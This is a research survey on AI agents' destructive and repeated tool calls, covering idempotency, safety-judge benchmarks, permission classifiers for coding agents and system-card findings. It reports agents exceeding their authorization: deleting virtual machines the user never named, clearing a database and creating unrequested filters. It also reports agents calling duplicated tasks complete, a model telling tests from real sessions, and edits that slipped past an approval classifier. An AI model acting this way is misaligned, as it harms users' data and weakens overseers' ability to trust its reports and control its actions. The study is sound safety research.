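Whether a repeat does harm depends on whether the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once:

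a[a[s]] = a[s]

An action is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, as with cancelling an order but not charging a card. Kovalenko and Redchych tested for this by running each of the benchmark's functions twice. Removing a file counted as idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying a file did not. Idempotence is separate from reversibility. Deleting clients_2019 twice does no more damage than deleting it once, but without a backup the damage is permanent.

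Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents' tasks produce duplicates, using nine models, six simulated services and 25,930 runs. The tasks included billing customers and announcing software releases, and the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. For the six strongest models, the results depended heavily on the fault:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
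|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It was still pending and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the agents checked, found the completed action and moved on. When the request was still pending, the same check found nothing, so they sent it again and both copies took effect. Duplication rates for pending requests ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. The 74% rate came instead from duplicates made by the network, where the agent saw no error to react to.

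These rates are therefore weak evidence that models misunderstand their tools. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates when a request may be pending for an unknown time. Until it takes effect, a delayed request looks identical to a failed one, so an agent that eventually retries failed requests will also retry any request delayed for longer than the agent waits. Waiting works if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait achieved only 84%.

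An idempotency key solves most of this problem. The agent attaches a unique label to a request and reuses it for every retry, and the service carries out at most one request with that label. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the label from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. When Li let every non-idempotent write accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases with pending requests, agents had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

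An idempotency key makes a tool call safe to retry, but it doesn't show whether the first call took effect. In the experiments in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a system with its outcome check turned off still blocked duplicates but left uncertain outcomes unresolved.

Agents were more careful when they could see that they lacked information. When a service offered no way to check a write, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of the runs in which the write had taken effect despite an error, and created duplicates in 13%. When they could check an up-to-date list, duplicates rose to 28%, because the agents trusted a list that couldn't show a pending request. Agents' final reports rarely revealed the duplicates, and across the main experiment, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that had produced one.

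Li also looked at whether agents were more careful with writes that can't be undone, such as sending emails. After an ambiguous error, agents repeated an irreversible write without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that irreversibility made the agents more careful.

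## Sorting tool calls by harm and reversibility when asked

An agent that sends the same email twice may not know that sending an email can't be undone, or it may know and fail to act on that knowledge. Asking the model directly helps tell these explanations apart. Current models label single functions about as consistently as people do. They do worse at judging whole runs, and worse still when the answer depends on what the user meant to allow.

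### Labelling functions one at a time

For their benchmark, Kovalenko and Redchych needed to know which of 128 functions are destructive. The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app and a trading account. By running each function and comparing the state before and after, they found 79 that only read and 49 that write. Running a function doesn't settle whether a write is destructive, which they define as deleting or overwriting data, reaching other people, moving money or acting on the physical world. So Kovalenko, Redchych and two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each labelled all the functions without seeing the others' labels. On the 49 writes, they agreed as follows:

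| Pair | Same label | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | 48 | 0.95 |
| Kovalenko and Fable 5.1 | 46 | 0.86 |
| Kovalenko and Opus 5.5 | 45 | 0.81 |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | 43 | 0.74 |
| Redchych and Fable 5.1 | 40 | 0.61 |
| Redchych and Opus 5.5 | 39 | 0.57 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Opus 5.5 marked 16 functions as destructive and Fable 5.1 marked 17, so they would have agreed on about 55% of the writes by chance. They actually agreed on 98%, which gives a κ of about 0.95. A version of κ for all four annotators was 0.75.

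Kovalenko agreed with both models more often than with Redchych. Redchych alone marked six functions as destructive, including moving a file and pressing a car's brake pedal. Part of this gap may be because Redchych worked only from a review sheet, while the other three also had the simulators' source code. The two models agreed almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because models from one company may share the same mistakes.

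On three functions, both people gave one answer and both models gave the other:

| Function | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file's contents | Not destructive | Destructive |
| Removing an empty directory | Destructive | Not destructive |
| Filing a support ticket | Not destructive | Destructive |

Neither side was consistently more cautious. The models applied the definition literally to overwriting. They also have a good argument about the empty directory, because anyone who knows its name can create it again. The right label for filing a ticket depends on whether filing one counts as reaching the staff who will read it. These are all disagreements about what counts as destructive, and they could arise even if the annotators agreed completely about what each function does. Nobody disputed that deleting a file, sending a message or booking a flight is destructive. Most of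 the disputed labels in Waghmare and Sufi's registry were also in the middle classes.

For the final labels, Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any annotator had marked it so, which gave 24 destructive functions. This choice has a large effect on counts. One model made 70 unrequested destructive calls by Kovalenko's labels and 201 by the final labels.

### Recognising risk in recorded runs

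Some calls are dangerous only because of what came before them. In *R-Judge*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) gave models 569 records of agent runs and asked whether the agent had acted safely. The runs average 2.6 turns, and 52.7% are unsafe. In one, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too. In another, the user's notes contain a planted instruction to give a guest permanent access to the smart lock.

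A model can make two kinds of error on this task. A miss is a dangerous action judged safe, and a false alarm is a safe action judged dangerous. Yuan and colleagues ranked the models by a score that combines precision P, the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe runs that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4o scored highest of the 11 models, at 74.45%, and random guessing scored 51.32%. A model that called every run unsafe would have scored 69%, higher than the other ten models. Llama-2-7b came close to calling every run unsafe on the runs that tested planted instructions, where it flagged 91.5% of the unsafe runs and 92.5% of the safe ones.

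GPT-4o was overcautious about planted instructions but more likely to miss accidental dangers. With planted instructions, it missed 8.5% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 58% of the safe ones. When the danger was an accident, as with the security cameras, it missed 28% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 11% of the safe ones.

Specialized models have since almost solved R-Judge. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a guard model, trained to judge what other models do, that has only 4 billion parameters. Its F1 is 92.7% on R-Judge and 74.3% on a harder successor, ATBench (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). ATBench has 1,000 synthetic runs, 497 of them unsafe. The runs average nine turns and are about eight times as long as R-Judge's. Many scenarios come in a safe and an unsafe version, and in some runs the danger enters several turns before it takes effect.

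The table gives results for the 1,000 runs. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall. The last row shows a judge that flags everything.

| Model | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 40% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.0% | 18% | 74.9% |
| AgentDoG 4B (first version) | 11.1% | 60% | 71.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96.2% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Flag every run | 0% | 100% | 66.4% |

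GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are less than two points apart on F1, but GPT-5.4 has more than twice as many false alarms and Gemini has more than twice as many misses. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed for moderating conversations, flags almost no tool calls.

Identifying the type of harm is harder for models than noticing that a run is unsafe. GPT-5.4 chose the correct type from ten options in 30.2% of the unsafe runs. The answer key lists only one type per run even when several are plausible, which lowers this figure somewhat. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

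A model's score can depend heavily on the test set. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports an F1 of 93.0% for the first AgentDoG model on an early version of ATBench, 22 points above the model's score in the table. The table uses a later version, whose runs are more than twice as long. The early test may also have resembled the model's training data, because the model and the benchmark come from the same project (*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, 2026).

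An agent has to decide before it acts, while a judge who reads a finished run can already see the damage. TS-Bench, a benchmark from *ToolSafe* (2026), comes closer to the agent's position. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the judge sees the available tools, the history so far and one proposed call. On one part of TS-Bench, Llama Guard 3 classified 74.75% of calls correctly but caught only 21.87% of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3's other scores imply that about 29% of the calls in that part are unsafe, so a judge that approved every call would have been right about 71% of the time. TS-Guard, a model trained for this task, classified 91.72% of calls correctly and caught 89.49% of the unsafe ones.

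### Classifiers that approve commands

Several companies now use such judgments to decide what their coding agents may do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second Claude model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so that neither can influence it to approve an action. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer for actions that would leave its sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this reviewer on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their instructions and on real actions that users had approved.

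Independent researchers have tested these systems on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear, such as "cancel those old jobs" when some of the jobs belong to colleagues. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 such requests with an answer key for each, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same requests to compare three products. The published error rates differ enormously:

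| Product | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | 80% | 31% |

Anthropic's 17% figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more precise because it was measured on 10,000 ordinary calls. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which a single clearly dangerous command appeared among the routine permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89%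 for the classifier.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorized the action. For example, it identified that the agent was about to overwrite a project's shared history, but treated the user's instruction to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes) as permission.

The much higher miss rates in the independent tests also mostly reflect problems with authorization. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. A classifier can't apply a rule it hasn't been given, although it could still block the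 action and ask.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. False alarms fell to 2% or 3%. The original error rates therefore reflect missing information at least as much as the classifiers' judgment. In a separate test with nine models, stating the rules didn't help with job cancellations, because a command may identify a job only by number and the owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool output. The models missed 55% of the forbidden cancellations without the rules, 60% with them, and 4% with both the rules and the tool outputs.

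Some of the remaining misses involved reversibility. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. With the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was reversible, limited or small, which, even if true, doesn't justify doing something the user has ruled out.

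Classifiers can also fail because some actions never reach them. Claude Code let agents edit files inside a project without a classifier check, on the grounds that developers can review them through version control. Ji and colleagues found that when the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often instead edited the file listing the jobs or stored objects. When these unchecked edits are counted, 81.0% of the forbidden actions went through.

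### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that 2% of an agent's calls are destructive and that a classifier is right 95% of the time on both destructive and harmless calls. Out of 10,000 calls:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

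The classifier raises 680 alarms, of which 190 (about 28%) are correct. It flags nearly all of the destructive calls, but harmless calls are so much more common that the 5% it flags by mistake outnumber the correct alarms.

In general, if b is the share of calls that are destructive, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For the same classifier, this share depends heavily on b:

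| Destructive calls | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

About half the runs in R-Judge and ATBench are unsafe, so precision on those benchmarks is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. The right value of b also depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. In the basic conversations of Kovalenko and Redchych's benchmark, 30% of the calls in the model solutions are destructive, because users often ask for messages, bookings and payments. Calls that a user would want stopped are far rarer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven.

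Accuracy doesn't show any of this. In the 2% example, a classifier that approved every call would be 98% accurate, while the one that catches 190 of the 200 destructive calls is 95% accurate.

Anthropic's classifier has two stages partly to deal with this problem. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reasons only about the flagged calls, which lowers false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary calls and raises misses to 17% of dangerous ones. If ten calls in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), about 1% of alarms would be correct after the first stage and about 17% would be correct after both.

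A low share of correct alarms doesn't make a classifier useless. If p is the probability that a flagged call is destructive, blocking it is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

At 28%, this holds whenever a miss is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. Deleting the only copy of clients_2019 surely passes that threshold, since a false alarm often does little harm. After four of the seven denied Codex actions, the agent found a safer way to continue.

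### Searching for a way back

These judges all base their opinions on a description. POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, whose scoring rule appeared earlier, instead starts with an expert writing down which tools undo which others, under what conditions and with what losses. For an airline, the notes might record that a customer can change back to the old flight by paying the fare difference, and that nobody can retrieve a certificate once it has been emailed. Before each call that would change something, a program rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far. It then works backwards through the proposed calls, looking for a step to undo each one, and blocks them if it can't find a complete sequence that scores high enough.

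No language model takes part in the decision. When POLAR refuses a call, it identifies the step that has no acceptable undo, so a person can check the reason against the expert's notes. But the notes may be wrong, and POLAR doesn't run the undo sequence or simulate its result to check that it works.

Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a textual judge adapted from InferAct, which uses GPT-4o-mini to review each proposed change. They tested six agents on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Of the 18 combinations of agent and domain, POLAR raised the average task reward in eight and the textual judge raised it in nine. POLAR did better than the textual judge for all six agents on airline tasks, but worse for five of the six in each of the other two domains.

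Even the airline gains may not come from searching for an undo sequence. In one test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the test gives no sign that the search did better than refusing almost everything. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may benefit simply from making fewer changes.

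In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, because these involve people outside the system. Both are common requests, which fits the earlier suggestion that POLAR loses reward by refusing what customers want. Kang and colleagues did not label the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so POLAR's misses and false alarms are unknown.

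## What agents do when the task does not mention risk

A classifier that reviews tool calls only has to judge whether they are dangerous, while an agent usually has a task to finish, such as booking a flight or tidying a folder, and nobody mentions what might go wrong. A harmless run is weak evidence that the agent recognised the risks. A harmful run is slightly more informative, because if an agent deletes something that nobody asked it to delete, whatever it knew about the deletion didn't stop it.

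Published rates of such behaviour range from well under 1% to more than 20%. Much of the spread comes from how strongly each test encourages the behaviour.

### Counting destructive calls that nobody requested

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a widely used ranking of how well models call tools. The model talks with a scripted user and works on the eight simulated services whose functions Kovalenko and Redchych labelled. After each user message, a checker compares the state of the services with the state that a reference solution produces. The steps in between don't affect the score, so a model can delete a file and recreate it without losing a point. A model that asks for confirmation first fails the turn, because the scripted user never answers. In the basic set of 200 conversations, the reference solutions include destructive calls in 322 of 734 user turns and contain no requests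 for confirmation.

CAREFUL-Bench, by Kovalenko and Redchych, adds a second score to the same runs. It takes the log of a finished conversation, executes the model's tool calls again one at a time in the simulator, and saves the state after each. It does the same with the reference solution. For each user turn, it then computes

unrequested destructive calls = Σ max(n_model(f) − n_ref(f), 0)

where the sum runs over the 24 functions labelled destructive, and n_model(f) and n_ref(f) are the numbers of times the model and the reference solution called function f. Suppose the user asks for one file to go, so the reference solution deletes once. A model that deletes twice and also sends a message has made two unrequested destructive calls. A conversation counts as a safe success if it passes the original checker with no such calls and no harmful repeats, such as a second identical payment.

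The formula counts functions and ignores their targets, so a model that deletes the wrong file instead of the right one gets a count of zero. The original checker will still fail the model for leaving the wrong state.

Kovalenko and Redchych scored 11 open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, and two of Anthropic's. These are some of the results on the basic set:

| Model | Official score | Safe successes | Unrequested destructive calls |
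|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

The leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, loses 14.5 points because in 29 of the 200 conversations it reached the right final state but made at least one unrequested destructive call on the way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 loses only five conversations and overtakes it. Averaged over all four sets of conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B falls from 70.1% to 53.6% and Sonnet from 64.9% to 59.1%. The drop hardly depends on who labeled the writes as destructive or ordinary. With any one annotator's labels, Llama-xLAM-2-8B still loses at least 14 points on the basic set.

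The safe score understates how often weak models make unrequested destructive calls, because these calls don't lower the score in conversations that fail for other reasons. Falcon3-7B made 137 of them and lost only one point. This is partly why the 11 open models rank in almost the same order on both scores.

Many of these calls came in the one set, out of four, that withholds a function the task needs until a later turn. The right response is to report that the function is missing and wait. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls on that set and xLAM-2-3B made 129, up from 17 on the basic set. The models often substituted a destructive function for the missing one. This doesn't prove that they represented the substitute as harmless, because a model may represent that a call overwrites a file and also that the user won't mind.

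The Claude models also inspected the state more before they finished. On the basic set, Sonnet made 459 reads beyond the reference solution and Haiku made 423, compared with 67 for Llama-xLAM-2-8B. None of these extra reads repeated an earlier one unless something had changed in between. An uncertain agent should inspect the state, but doing so can't fully explain careful behaviour, because xLAM-2-3B made as few unrequested destructive calls as Sonnet with only 104 extra reads.

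### Effect hints and requests for permission

If agents act destructively because they can't tell which tools are destructive, labeling the tools should help. Kovalenko and Redchych added three of the Model Context Protocol's four hints to every function description, leaving out the one about outside parties. They changed nothing else and tested seven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The hints changed average official scores by at most 1.9 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Over all 800 conversations, unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models, including Haiku (from 201 to 193), and rose for the other five, including Qwen3-8B (from 256 to 301). The significance tests compare which conversations passed, not how many destructive calls occurred, so they could have missed a small effect on the calls.

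One possible explanation is that the hints repeated what the models could already infer from names like "delete_message". Another is that the models took in the new information but didn't treat it as a reason to act differently. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody told the models to use the hints. It still suggests that a label alone is a poor safeguard, at least for small models.

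In another condition, the scripted user could answer. If the model asked to confirm an action that the reference solution also takes, the user agreed. If the model proposed only destructive actions that the reference solution doesn't take, the user refused and repeated the request. If the model asked about missing details, the user just repeated the request. Haiku's average score rose by 4.4 points, most clearly in the conversations where the user had replied.

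But models hardly ever asked for permission. Of the 800 conversations, 712 require at least one destructive call. Haiku completed six of these while getting confirmation for every destructive call and making no unrequested ones. Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one this way, and six other models completed none. Sonnet ran only on the basic set, where it completed none of 178 this way. Some of the same models passed hundreds of conversations under the official checker. Even when Qwen3-8B got permission, it didn't always act. It received 38 yes answers, made the approved call after 11 of them and made no call after 15.

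The 712 figure is less alarming than it looks, because the user had already asked for these actions, usually with every detail, and the models had no instruction to confirm. Answering "delete draft.txt" with "are you sure?" is often just a nuisance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) lists needless requests for confirmation among the faults that a monitor should catch. Still, the result shows that the models don't ask for confirmation by default, so a developer who wants it has to request it or enforce it.

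Kovalenko and Redchych had a budget of $100 for commercial models, which was too little to test Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. Their evidence is therefore mostly about models much weaker than the ones that companies trust with live systems.

### Where mistakes cost the most

An extra search wastes a little time, but an extra cancellation can ruin a task. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, estimated the difference from runs on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They compared each run with a successful reference run and fitted

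log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ d_change + β₂ d_read

Here p is the probability of success, d_change is how far the run's number of state-changing calls differs from the reference, and d_read is the same for calls that only read. The exponential of β₁ or β₂ is an odds ratio, the factor by which each further call of difference multiplies the odds of success:

| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, reading | Retail, state-changing | Retail, reading |
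|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

If GPT-5 would otherwise have a 50% chance of completing an airline task, one extra or missing state-changing call lowers that chance to about 12%, while one extra or missing read-only call lowers it to 49%.

Part of this follows from how τ-bench scores runs. It grades the final state, so a run with the wrong number of changes will usually fail, while an extra search can't alter the state. The regression also treats a missing change like an extra one, so it doesn't show whether agents made too many changes or too few. It does support putting checks at the few steps that change something, which make up about 14% to 18% of the total.

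Cuadron and colleagues did this with a second model that intercepts each state-changing call, describes it in plain language and asks the user to confirm. The agents in CAREFUL-Bench almost never asked for confirmation themselves. Cuadron and colleagues' system also reminds the agent of the rules and trims older parts of the conversation. It raised Qwen3-Thinking's success by about 11% on retail tasks, with a simulated user answering the questions. Because the system combined all three measures, confirmation may account for only part of the gain.

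### Office tasks with hidden constraints

Users in CAREFUL-Bench mostly make plain requests. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a routine request conflicts with something the agent has to find out for itself. It uses working copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Of its 44 tasks, 24 contain a trap, such as confidential files in a folder that the user wants to share, or a note from the lawyers saying that nobody may amend the contracts yet. A program scores each run by comparing the databases before and after it. Harmful actions bring the score below zero, doing nothing earns zero, and completing the task safely earns up to 1.

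The table shows results in an agent framework named OpenClaw. The models had guides to each service and a general prompt.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Trap tasks with a harmful action | Trap tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
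| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

The harmful actions include leaks and changes to access rights as well as deletions. With only 24 trap tasks, the rates are imprecise. The plausible range is 8% to 40% for Opus 4.6 and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The table still suggests that competence and caution are separate, because Opus 4.6 completed more of the ordinary tasks than any other model and also tied for the highest rate of harm.

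An agent can also have a low rate of harm because it is unable to do the tasks. Without the guides and the general prompt, the six models acted harmfully in 0% to 4% of trap runs, but they completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4's 7% is partly due to refusals. In 39 runs it gave up after a warning, unrelated to the trap, that authentication was disabled.

The general prompt contained five safety rules, so the agents in the table had received some warning. The prompt did not consistently reduce harm. For Flash-Lite in Google's Gemini CLI, removing the prompt but keeping the guides raised the rate of harm from 33% to 48%. In OpenClaw, the same model's rate was lower without the prompt (18%) than with it (23%).

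Some of the harm came from agents doing more than they were asked. Opus 4.6 was asked to clean up a mailbox once and created at least 23 permanent filters. GLM-5 removed a protected user from a Slack channel without checking whether that person was on leave. In the contracts task, Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code found the lawyers' note and recognised that it forbade the changes. It then mistook the note for a planted instruction, which the safety rules told it to ignore, and altered all five contracts.

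Li and colleagues designed the trap tasks to provoke violations, so the 23% rate doesn't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary office work. The study also has no human results for comparison.

### Frontier models near a destructive shortcut

Anthropic's main new concern about Claude Mythos Preview was reckless shortcuts taken to help the user. The model's system card reports two tests that Anthropic ran for this behavior.

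The simulated-production test starts the model partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects. Time is short, no human is available, and the tempting solution would disrupt other people or services. Another model invents the tool results, so no real systems are affected. The test also penalises giving up too early, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs and gave up too early in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, reports combined failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6.

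This is a large improvement in a short time, and the combined measure rules out the simplest explanation for it. However, the model may have behaved well because the scenario looked artificial. In a separate experiment in the same card, outside testers asked Mythos Preview to distinguish real sessions from reproductions, and it was right 78% of the time. This doesn't show that it suspected the production test was artificial, but the 0.3% rate comes from simulated emergencies and may not hold in real ones.

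For its resampling test, Anthropic searched logs of real internal Claude Code sessions for moments when a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forced a change through Git without explicit permission. It cut each log off just before that action, had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next action, and used another model to judge whether the choice was destructive. Whichever model the sessions came from, both models chose destructive actions less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6. The size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions.

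These rates don't measure how often agents act destructively overall, because every session in the sample had already led to destruction once. They also cover only one action, so a model that first lists the files and then deletes them looks safe. But the test does show that an agent's choice can vary between runs. When Opus 4.6 was returned to the exact point where it had once done damage, it usually did something else. The earlier conversation was identical, so whatever the agent had read about the risk can't by itself explain why it acted destructively the first time.

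Later system cards report mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model takes far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model does slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment tests overall and still sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic also examined the model's internals during such actions, which is relevant to why a correct judgment may not prevent them.

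OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to act in ways that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI rates such behaviour as severity 3. Before releasing Sol in June 2026, it replayed internal coding sessions up to a certain point, let the model continue with simulated tools, and used a monitoring model to grade the results. Monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase. OpenAI attributes this to Sol being too eager to finish and treating actions as permitted unless someone has clearly forbidden them. Prompts that stress persistence can make this worse.

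OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, across 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. These flags include misuse of passwords and disabled safeguards as well as deletions. Astra more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but on tasks where neither model mentioned this, it still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. At Sol's overall rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would see 13 or 14 severe flags daily.

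OpenAI also ran the models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar resources. Each task had a safe solution. One version of the prompt included a confirmation policy, which lists the situations in which the model must stop and ask:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
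| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last row depend on a narrow definition of "destructive". Kovalenko and Redchych would also count payments and messages to other people as destructive, and those errors persist. OpenAI's models seem to have learned caution about deletion sooner than about spending money.

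The policy affected Sol much more than the hints in CAREFUL-Bench affected the models tested there. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and OpenAI trains its models to follow such policies, so the results are only roughly comparable. Unlike the hints, which only describe a tool, the policy specifies how the model should act. Kovalenko and Redchych left open whether an explicit instruction would help, and it apparently does for Sol, a much stronger model.

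### Command, environment or permission

An agent that destroys something may have misjudged what the command does, what the command will act on, or what the user has allowed. Three deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol show that these errors are hard to tell apart from the outside.

The best documented case comes from OpenAI's June system card. A user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and force-removed working copies of code. Afterwards it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

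Sol clearly acted without permission, since the user had named three machines and Sol cleaned up three others. Misunderstanding the command is the least likely explanation, because Git normally refuses to remove a working copy that contains uncommitted changes unless the removal is forced, although an agent may also add the force option out of habit. It is unclear whether Sol misunderstood the environment. It may have believed that the user had got the numbers wrong and meant machines 5, 6 and 7, or it may have known that these were different machines and treated the request as general permission to clean up. The summary is consistent with both explanations. Either way, the case resembles the missing-function conversations in CAREFUL-Bench, where the agent also couldn't do what the user had asked and did something related instead.

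The other two cases come from users. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of a message from Sol saying that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and cleared a database's tables. Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and they often reset a database so that each test starts clean. Sol may not have represented that these tests would clear the tables, which would be a mistake about the command. Or it may have represented this but taken the database for a disposable copy, which would be a mistake about the environment. It is also unclear what the user permitted, because a user who asks for tests has allowed them to run but hasn't agreed to lose the data.

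Sol's admission doesn't show whether it had represented the tests' consequences before the call. Sol wrote it after the tables were empty, when anyone could see that the tests had been destructive, and "mistakenly" is a plausible word to use at that point in either case.

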